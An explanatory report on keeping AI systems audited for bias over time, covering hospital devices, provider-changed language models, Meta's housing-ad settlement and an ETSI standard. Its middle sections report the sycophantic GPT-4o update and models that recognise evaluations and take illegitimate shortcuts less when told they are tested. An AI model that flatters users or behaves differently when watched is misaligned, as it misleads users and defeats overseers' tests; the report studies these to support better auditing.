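### What a hospital would need to check for itself

A hospital that wanted to check a device locally would have to save every prediction, including those for patients the device did not flag, and the device version that made it. It would also need to link each prediction to the patient's outcome and group. Grouping patients by race and sex may not be enough. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, a study of another surgical model, found blind spots among patients transferred from other hospitals.

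Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 operations a year, a fifth of them on Black patients, and 2% of all patients develop pneumonia. That gives 32 cases among Black patients. If the model detects 72% of these cases, as the pneumonia model did for patients overall at the start of Davis and colleagues' study, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the hospital could easily overlook a fall of ten points. With the combined records of 25 similar hospitals, the margin would be about three points.

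False alarms are easier to check because most patients don't develop pneumonia. The same hospital would have 1,568 Black patients without pneumonia, enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within about two percentage points. A hospital could therefore monitor false alarms by itself and pool its data with others to monitor missed cases. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same version of the device, which may become less common because FDA accepts local updates.

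Treatment can also distort the results. If the model warns that a patient is likely to get pneumonia and nurses prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. A group that receives better preventive care would then seem to have more false alarms, even if the model's warnings were equally justified for everyone. Hospitals would need to record what staff did after each warning, or run a new version for a few weeks without showing its predictions to anyone.

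Finally, someone needs the authority to act on the results. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The purchase contract is a good place to settle this, because the hospital will also want advance notice of updates, results for each patient group and the right to restore the previous version. In its 2024 guidance, FDA asks makers whether users will be able to refuse an update, but does not require makers to offer that choice.

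## Language models changed by their providers

A hospital can negotiate for the right to refuse a device update. A company that uses a large language model seldom has that choice, because the model usually runs on its provider's servers and the provider decides when to change it.

Suppose the supermarket from the earlier examples uses a language model to score job applications. Its software sends each application to the provider with instructions and a model identifier, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and receives a score. The supermarket controls the instructions, the applicant information it sends, the identifier, a few settings, and what happens to people with low scores. The provider controls the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its replies), the hardware, the safety filters and the default settings. If the supermarket instead buys a tool from a software company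 that uses another company's model, it may not know which model scores its applicants.

### What can change behind a name

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes "version drift", which is a change in how a provider runs a model, from "product drift", which is a change in which model answers. Product drift includes replacing or retiring a model.

| Change | Example | What the deployer notices |
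|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the same model differently | In July 2026 Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter | The name stays the same, but some replies may differ |
| The provider puts another model behind the name | On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | The old name still works, and Google's changelog mentions the switch |
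| The provider retires the model | Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026 | The deployer has to choose another model |

Some model identifiers are aliases, which a provider redirects to newer models over time. Mistral, a French developer, warns that changes can affect users of its aliases without notice. Other identifiers include a date or version number and are supposed to refer to a fixed model, but the system around the model can still change. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can change the same model's output. Anthropic promises fixed versions but excludes infrastructure, routing, filters and default settings from the promise.

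Two names can also refer to one set of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. A bias test of one would not fully cover the other, since a safeguard such as a filter can make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

A deployer that runs a model's weights on its own computers decides when the model changes. In May 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its serverless service, which Facchini had used to reach the model. DeepSeek had published the weights, so a company with its own copy could have kept using and testing the model. That company would have needed powerful hardware and would have missed later improvements. It would also have had to keep checking for bias, because its pool of applicants could change even if the model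 didn't.

### An experiment with invented founders

Facchini had language models act as investors to test how long a bias measurement stays accurate. In each request, a model read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed.

The 36 names, half of them women's, came from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latino, Kurdish and Roma. The six universities came in pairs from three countries, with one elite university in each pair: Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, and Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining each name with each university gave 216 founders. Each run presented every founder to the model 25 times, for 5,400 requests. Facchini made 46 runs, or 248,400 requests, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

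The main measure is the premium for elite education:

premium = (average offer to elite graduates − average offer to other graduates) ÷ standard deviation of all offers

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated offers that averaged about €121,000 and were €16,950 higher for elite graduates than for the others. The standard deviation of the offers, a measure of their spread, was about €36,000, so the premium was 0.47 standard deviations.

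### The same model a year later

Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's preferences in standard deviations, where a negative number means a disadvantage.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
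|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university over non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French names over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma names over White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese universities over American ones | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British universities over American ones | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The education premium had shrunk by about a fifth and the French premium had disappeared. Almost all of the fall in the education premium came from the gap between Harvard and Utah. A Harvard graduate received €29,269 more than a Utah graduate in 2025 and €17,629 more in 2026. The gaps between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin barely changed.

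An auditor using impact ratios would have missed all of this. GPT-4.1 invested in every founder in both years, so every group had a selection rate of 100% and an impact ratio of 1.00.

The strength of the evidence for these changes depends partly on how one counts the replies. If each reply is counted separately, the falls in the education and French premiums are unlikely to be due to chance. But the replies concern only 36 names, six of them French, so a change in how the model treated just one or two French names would have moved the average for French founders. Facchini therefore uses a stricter test of whether a result would be likely to hold for other names.

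Because Facchini looked at nine effects, the stricter test also multiplies the smallest probability by nine. For French names, this raises the probability of a change this large arising by chance from 1.5% to 13%, well above the usual 5% limit. None of the nine effects falls below 5% on its own, but testing them together gives a probability of 0.5%. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences changed, but much weaker evidence that any particular preference did.

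Nobody outside OpenAI knows why it changed. The prompts were identical to the last character, so they were not the cause. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model or replaced it without saying so. Facchini did not record which model answered in 2025, and relies on the original program code to show that the requests went to GPT-4.1. The October run suggests that the education premium normally varies little, since it moved by only 0.01 in five weeks, but a single repeat is weak evidence.

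### What the replacements did

Facchini also tested the replacements the four providers offered for the old models. The figures for the old models come from September 2025, except those for GPT-4.1, which Facchini tested on the same day as its successor.

| Provider | Older model | Elite premium | Newer model | Elite premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 (0.37) | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 (0.34) |
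| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 (0.24) | V4 Pro | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 (0.23) | Large 2512 | €19,691 (0.51) |

All 16 runs with the language-learning pitch, including two with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, favoured both elite graduates and women. The models otherwise had little in common, and comparisons between them sometimes depend on whether the premium is measured in euros or standard deviations. Mistral's newer model gave elite graduates a smaller advantage in euros than its older one, but more than twice the advantage in standard deviations, because its offers were less spread out.

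DeepSeek's change would matter most to an auditor. The older model funded elite graduates slightly more often and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The newer one gave funded elite graduates only €9,403 more but funded them far more often. The study's funding rates can be converted into impact ratios:

| DeepSeek model | Elite graduates funded | Others funded | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1, September 2025 | 62.3% | 55.5% | 0.89 |
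| V4 Pro, September 2026 | 90.6% | 57.1% | 0.63 |

If education were a protected characteristic, the older model would have been above the four-fifths benchmark and its replacement far below it. A fund that relied on its audit of the older model would have wrongly concluded that the replacement was also above the benchmark. A fund that tracked only the size of its investments would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

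Only DeepSeek's change in the education premium remains significant after the strictest correction. The comparisons for DeepSeek, Google and Mistral also span a year, so each provider's old model might have changed too if it had stayed in service.

Some models' premiums changed within weeks. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within a single run, so the model may just be erratic. Facchini cannot say whether the change in Claude was lasting or noise.

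The premium also appeared with pitches other than the language-learning one. In October Facchini tried six models on six pitches, including logistics software and a marketplace for children's clothes. The premium passed the strict test in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium varied a good deal from pitch to pitch.

These results do not prove unlawful discrimination. Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini accepts that paying more for an elite degree might make economic sense. ChatGPT supplied the founders' names, and nobody checked whether people would associate those names with the intended groups. Facchini also settled on the theory after seeing the results from September 2025 and September 2026, so those rounds fit the theory but do not independently test it.

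### Auditing families, recording versions and testing again

Facchini proposes auditing whole families of models, because the direction of the bias survived every replacement. A finding that language models favour elite graduates would have been as true in October 2026 as in September 2025. But a DeepSeek customer could not have learned from it that the impact ratio had fallen from 0.89 to 0.63, and the size of a gap often matters to a regulator. Facchini also picked the education premium because it was large and common to all the models. Other biases may be less durable, as the French premium was in GPT-4.1. Testers can use a family audit to decide what to look for, but someone still has to measure the model in use.

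The second proposal is for providers to identify the exact version behind every response, and for deployers to keep that record. If a rejected applicant complained a year later, the supermarket could find out which model had scored the application and whether an audit covered it. In 2026 the providers already returned a model name with each response, but Claude's premium changed even though the name always matched the one Facchini had requested. Facchini therefore wants responses to include a "fingerprint" that changes with the provider's set-up. Facchini also wants deployers to save their own prompts and scoring rules, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

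Facchini's third proposal is to repeat the audit when something changes, such as when a provider announces a model's retirement or redirects a model name. This event-triggered evaluation works only if the deployer learns of the event in time. A document review in the study compared the notice companies promise with the notice they actually gave.

| Company | Minimum notice for standard models | What happened |
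|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 will stay until at least September 2027 |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only the removal date of DeepSeek-V3.1 is documented |

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the GPT-4.1 version in the study on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less than six months' notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance warning of changes, and the companies make these promises only in documentation that they can edit.

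People who use a chatbot directly may get less warning. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them available to companies whose software called them by name. HR staff who used one of those models in ChatGPT to compare candidates had 15 days to adjust. OpenAI also says in its *Model Release Notes* that it will keep adjusting how long ChatGPT's models spend on a problem, which could change their answers even if no model is retired.

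Three months is still enough time to test a replacement, since one of Facchini's runs of 5,400 requests took just over an hour. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The supermarket could score its current applicants with both models, act only on the old model's scores, and calculate each group's selection rate under each model. The work would be wasted only if the provider soon replaced the model again.

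Providers can also discontinue the tools used to test models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation service and directed customers to another product, Promptfoo. A deployer that had built its bias tests on the OpenAI service would have to move them and check that the move had not changed the results.

Audits triggered by a provider's announcements miss unannounced changes in how the provider runs a model. To catch these, a deployer has to repeat the same test at regular intervals, with enough requests to detect the change. Facchini's 5,400 requests were enough to detect a change of about 0.10 in the education premium when counting each reply separately. A check with 600 would reliably detect only changes at least about three times as large. More repetitions would not make up for having only six French names, so a regular test also needs a longer list of names.

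### The GPT-4o update

Some changes make a model worse for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

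According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. During training, a model gets a reward for each answer and learns to produce answers that earn higher rewards. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

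The company had several chances to notice before release:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Standard test questions, including on behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | These concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Conversations with expert staff | Some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none named sycophancy as the problem |
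| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had favourable numbers for the update, but a few testers were uneasy about it because they had noticed something the company had no way of measuring. OpenAI went with the numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

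It helped that OpenAI still had the old version and could put it back. Individual users could also recognise the flattery and complain, because flattery is visible in a single conversation. No single letter showed the gap in the earlier example of 2,000 job references, so it would not have produced the same outcry.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for stopping a release, even when trials with users go well. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try the model by hand, and sometimes let volunteers use a new version first. It also promised to announce smaller updates and their known limitations. Deployers could use those announcements to decide when to retest. However, OpenAI made this promise about ChatGPT, and a company's own software may call a different version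 of the model.

Anthropic also tests for sycophancy before release, and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more likely to be a "wet blanket", with replies that were too discouraging or moralising. Measuring only flattery would have missed that side effect. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes results on bias, user wellbeing and its usage policy as broadly comparable to those of the previous Opus model. Such a comparison helps a deployer choose a model, but it cannot replace a test on the deployer's own task, such as an employer's check of which candidates the model would shortlist.

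### What providers measure in live use

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that when it tries a new version on a small share of users, it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how they use the product. After a release, it watches early use, user feedback and internal signals.

These measures are cheap and fast, and they cover far more conversations than any set of test questions. But they mostly record whether people are pleased, and a flattering model pleases people. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations concern a risky decision, such as stopping a medicine. The old model encourages the risky choice in 5 of them and the new one in 20, while the share of replies that users rate positively rises from 70% to 72%. The new model gets better ratings even though it gives dangerous encouragement four times as often.

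A provider could detect an increase in harmful encouragement by having trained reviewers or another model score a random sample of conversations each day, then comparing the rate with a limit set in advance. The sample would need to be fairly large. If the usual rate were 5 cases per 1,000 conversations, a daily sample of 1,000 would often contain anywhere from one to nine, so a high count on a single day would be weak evidence of an increase. If the rate rose to 20 per 1,000, the increase would be obvious within a day or two.

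Differences between groups are harder to monitor, because a chatbot's provider usually doesn't know a user's race and may not know their sex. User ratings could make the worse-served group look better served if that group complained less readily. In hiring, the deployer is better able to monitor these differences.

### Tests that models recognise

Even if providers added a test for every problem they discovered, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The figure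 also appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and many test scenarios are artificial enough to make anyone suspicious. However, there is some evidence that behaviour changes too. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

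In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

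What a model writes does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could correctly identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions.

None of these experiments measured bias between groups, but recognition of a test could distort such a measurement. Suppose a hiring model normally selects 40% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75, but selects 40% of both when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured selection rate for women will be 39% (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 30%), and the measured ratio will be 0.975. Repeating the test every week would give the same wrong result.

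Facchini's method offers some protection because each request described only one founder. A model might have recognized a request as a test, but the request did not include the other 215 founders or show which comparison mattered. An audit of past hiring decisions offers more protection, since the model made those decisions about real applicants. A new model has no such record, but the supermarket could build one before switching. It could send the new model real applications in exactly the format it uses every day, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a trial, and set the scores aside until there were enough to compare.

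## Court-supervised measurement of housing adverts: Meta

In June 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit by the US government by agreeing to measure who was seeing each housing advert while the advert ran, and to correct the delivery. It also agreed to report its results every four months until June 2026, with a federal court to settle disputes. Providers of language models, by contrast, largely decide for themselves whether to keep checking how their models treat different groups.

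According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the case against Meta was the US government's first on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in adverts for it. The government challenged three practices. Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by traits linked to race, sex and other protected characteristics, offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and used its own algorithm to choose which targeted users saw an advert.

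Meta denied wrongdoing and paid the maximum penalty, $115,054. It could end the first two practices by removing options from its menus, but the third needed continuing measurement because the algorithm chooses again every time there is space for an advert.

### How an advert for everyone can miss a group

Whenever a user opens Facebook, adverts compete for the space in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

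total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose a landlord targets every adult in a city, and Meta bids $10 per click on the landlord's behalf. Meta predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click, and gives the advert a quality score worth $0.05. The advert's total value is then $0.35 for a man and $0.25 for a woman. If the best competing advert is worth $0.30 for either, the landlord's advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. A difference of one percentage point in predicted click rate excludes all the women, although the landlord targeted them. Competition varies in real auctions, so the skew is usually partial.

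### Correcting an advert while it runs

Meta's answer was the Variance Reduction System, which it launched for American housing adverts in January 2023. The system works in a loop:

1. Meta estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning users who match the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one advert of any kind in the past 30 days.
2. Once enough people have seen the advert, Meta counts its impressions (single displays of the advert) by sex and estimated race.
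3. The system compares the two distributions.
4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the distributions closer together.
5. It measures again, and continues until the advert stops running.

In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid for women by 1.3 would raise the total value to $0.31, just enough to win. The real system is less direct because it has no data on each user's sex or race. A machine-learning model uses a numerical summary of the user to predict whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the gap. Imana and colleagues saw the system start to affect their test adverts after a few hours.

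The settlement weights each eligible user by the number of adverts they saw in the past 30 days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women see twice as many adverts, the baseline is two-thirds women.

Meta calls the remaining gap "variance", which here does not have its usual statistical meaning:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of baseline − share of the advert's impressions|

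This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to go to a different group to match the baseline. The table uses the example of an invented advert with 2,000 impressions.

| Group | Baseline | First 800 impressions | Next 1,200, after correction | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 62% | 52% | 56% |
| Black | 20% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 21% | 19% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
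| Variance | | 12% | 3% | 6% |

For the whole advert, the calculation is ½ × (6 + 5 + 1 + 0) = 6%, or 120 impressions. The correction brought the later impressions close to the baseline, but this figure also includes the early ones.

The government set its targets for coverage, the share of housing adverts whose variance is within a limit. The two limits are 10% and 5%, and this advert is within the 10% limit but not the 5% limit. If 81 of 100 adverts have a variance of 10% or less, coverage at that limit is 81%.

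### Estimating race from names and addresses

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and postal areas. The probability that someone belongs to a group is proportional to

share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group's national population living in the area

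Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and an area is home to 0.04% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its White population. Someone there with that surname has an 80% chance of being Black (0.5 × 0.04 ÷ (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01)).

Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%. It would count everyone in this example as Black, although one in five is White. A higher threshold would cause fewer mistakes but leave more people without a group. Some people are also more likely than others to be misclassified. A Black person with a common surname in a mostly White area will probably count as White, so the system could miss a failure to show adverts to people like them.

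Meta then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's results, tested the effect by inventing users and adverts and having Meta process them 30 times. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the variance of one advert ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its impressions were the same every time.

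A single advert's figure can therefore be badly wrong, but coverage across many adverts was steadier, between 30% and 35% for the 5% limit. Without noise it would have been 54%, so in this test the noise made Meta's results look worse. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) describes two situations in which noise could make Meta's results look better. One is when many adverts are just above a limit, which was not the case at the time. The other is when many adverts have few impressions, because Meta sets a count to zero if noise has made it negative. Guidehouse considered this adjustment reasonable.

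### Targets, reports and the court

The parties agreed on targets in January 2023 and raised them in stages during the year. The table shows coverage for adverts that had more than 1,000 impressions, with the target in brackets.

| Period | Sex, variance up to 10% | Race, variance up to 10% | Race, variance up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
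| September–December 2023 | 94.8% (91.7%) | 82.3% (81.0%) | 63.4% (61.0%) |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

Meta met every target in these four periods, including the separate targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions. In the last period, about one advert in seven still had a racial variance above 10%.

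Unlike Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, this arrangement sets a metric, an interval and a threshold. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta proposed the reviewer and paid its fees, but the government could object, and the court would choose if they could not agree. If Meta refused to give the reviewer information, the dispute could also go to the court. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. After two consecutive misses, the parties could start a dispute procedure, which required at least 60 days of talks before the government could ask the judge to act.

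The software could respond to a skewed advert within hours, but the institutions took months. Guidehouse published each report about two months after the period it covered. If delivery had gone wrong in January, the second report showing a failure would have appeared at the end of October, and the government might not have taken the matter to the judge until the end of December.

### What Guidehouse could check

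For each housing advert with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a disguised identification number, the impressions by group for the eligible and actual audiences, and Meta's own calculation of variance. It had no records of individual users. Its recalculated coverage figures matched Meta's in every case, which is unsurprising because both used the same formula and the same totals.

The invented data provided a better test, because Guidehouse could compare Meta's processing with its own. The comparison could reveal faulty code, but not whether Meta had counted real impressions correctly. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no information about costs.

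The checks found faults in Meta's sampling. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users per advert. While examining results from the invented data, it discovered that about 10% of its samples in late 2023 contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Its software was designed to raise an alert if more than 1% fell that short. Meta replaced the faulty software on 16 January 2024. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) had sampling data for only the last five weeks of the four-month period, so it had to extrapolate to the rest. It concluded that the possible error was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets.

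Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024) reported that Meta had also left some adverts out of the calculation because advertisers had labelled them as both housing and something else, such as credit. Guidehouse added them back, and Meta still met its targets. A reviewer who only repeated the final sum would probably have missed both problems.

### A test with paired adverts

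The compliance reports compare Meta's results with targets, not with what would have happened without the system. To measure the system's effect, Imana and colleagues, at Princeton University and the University of Southern California, bought each advert twice and labelled only one copy as housing. They used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta may reject a real housing advert that lacks the label.

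Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women, and gave the two copies separate audiences so the copies would not compete with each other. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers arranged the audiences so they could infer it from location. Six adverts, three repetitions, and separate tests for race and sex gave 36 pairs.

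| Result | Without the housing label | With the housing label |
|---|---|---|
| Racial variance above 10% | 18 of 18 adverts | 0 of 18 |
| Racial variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost per 1,000 people reached | | 12.0% higher |

Sex left less to correct, since variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the label.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline for the racial figures, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the labelled adverts. This is an important weakness, because the variance would still have looked low if the system had steered every advert towards the same wrong mix. However, the label clearly changed who saw the adverts. The hair product advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the label and 43–44% Black with it.

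Meta also says it uses the system for job and credit adverts, although the settlement did not require this and Meta had no agreed targets for them. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black users, and its variance stayed above 10%. The evidence is limited to one advert with three repetitions, but it suggests that the voluntary version was weaker.

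### Who pays for the correction

If a $20 advert would have reached 1,000 people, a 9.8% fall in reach means it reaches about 902, so the advertiser pays more for each person. In four of six comparisons with the hair advert, both groups saw it less often. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without either group gaining.

How much a smaller audience matters depends on what is being advertised. A landlord with one flat will let it to somebody, so showing the advert to fewer people mainly changes who might hear about it. But a bank that would lend to every qualified applicant may make fewer loans if fewer people see its advert.

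The extra cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Landlords could not do this themselves, because Meta does not let housing advertisers target people by race or sex, but Meta could split budgets for them using its own estimates.

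### How an advert can pass while people miss out

Delivery can be unequal in several ways and still meet the agreed limits. In each example below, the rest of the audience matches the baseline as closely as possible.

| Delivery | Variance | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men see the advert once each, and one woman sees it 100 times | 0% by sex | 99% of the people who see it are men |
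| Hispanic users are 8% of the baseline and never see the advert | 8% by race | A whole group misses out, but the advert is within the 10% limit |
| Half the impressions go to White women and half to Black men, in an audience with equal numbers of all four groups | 0% by sex and race | Black women and White men never see it |

The first example comes from Imana and colleagues, who recommend counting people instead of impressions. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), Ebadolahi, of the campaign group Upturn, objects that the system ignores combinations of characteristics, and the third example shows why. Ebadolahi also notes that the system covers only race and sex, although the Fair Housing Act protects other groups too, including disabled people and families with children.

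An impact ratio would flag both the second example and the earlier advert with a variance of 6%. For the earlier advert, Black users received three quarters of their baseline share of impressions (15 ÷ 20), while White users received 1.12 times theirs (56 ÷ 50). Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.67, well below four fifths.

Another problem is that coverage counts an advert with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. A target of 81% allows Meta to miss the limit on 19% of adverts, and Meta could choose the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using 32,867 political adverts, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta chose the largest housing adverts, and Guidehouse had the impression counts needed to check. Separate targets for small and large adverts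 would remove the opportunity.

The variance metric is a good measure of how far Meta's algorithm departs from the audience the advertiser chose, which was the conduct the government had challenged. Even a variance of zero would not show that access to housing had improved, because a landlord can achieve that while advertising only in a mostly White suburb, and because the metric does not record who applied for a home or got one.

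### After 27 June 2026

The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026. The public record is thin but shows no sign of an extension. The court docket had no entry after January 2023 when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy in November 2025, so neither side had by then asked the judge to enforce, extend or end the agreement. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports, the last covering the summer of 2024. At one report every four months, five more full periods would have followed before the deadline. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so later reports may exist that are not listed there.

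Meta has not publicly committed to keeping the system or announced that it has stopped using it. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced its launch for housing and its extension to American job and credit adverts that October. Three weeks after the deadline, the announcement had no update later than December 2023. Advertisers still have to label their adverts. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, Meta's help page in September still listed housing, employment, and financial products and services, the category that replaced credit in 2025. But the labels also restrict whom advertisers can target, so Meta could keep them even if it switched the correction off.

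The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, and the government's promise not to sue over these practices lasted only as long as the settlement. A new case would need evidence of how Meta delivers adverts now, but no court order now requires Meta to produce it. Outsiders can still collect some evidence themselves, since repeating all 36 paired tests would cost $1,440 in adverts.

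## Continuous auditing as a procedure: the ETSI standard and its statistics

Meta's settlement set a metric, an interval and targets for one company's adverts. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), technical specification TS 104 008, is a general procedure for setting such rules for any AI system. Organisations following it turn legal requirements into metrics, gather evidence automatically, and reassess the system on a schedule, after an update or when drift appears. ETSI is one of three organisations that the EU recognises as writers of European standards. When it announced the specification in January, it said that point-in-time audits were no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026).

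### From accounting to AI

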